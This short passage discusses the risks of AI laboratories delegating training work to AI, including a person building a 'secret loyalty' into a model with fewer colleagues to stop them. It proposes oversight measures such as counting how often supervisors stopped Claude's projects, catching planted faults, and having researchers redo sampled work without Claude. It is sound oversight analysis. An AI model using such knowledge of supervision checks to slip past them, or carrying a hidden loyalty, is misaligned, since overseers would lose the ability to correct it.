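Delegation in an AI laboratory has wider effects than delegation in most other firms. A benefits office that approves a faulty recommendation harms one claimant, whereas a laboratory whose supervisors approve a faulty change to its training methods can pass the fault on to every institution that uses its models. If AI did most of the training work, someone who wanted to build a secret loyalty into a model would also have fewer colleagues who could stop them.

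A laboratory could publish better measures of control than the share of work Claude leads, such as how often supervisors stopped or redirected Claude's projects and how many planted faults they caught. It could also have researchers repeat a sample of the work without Claude, to find out whether they still can and how long it takes.
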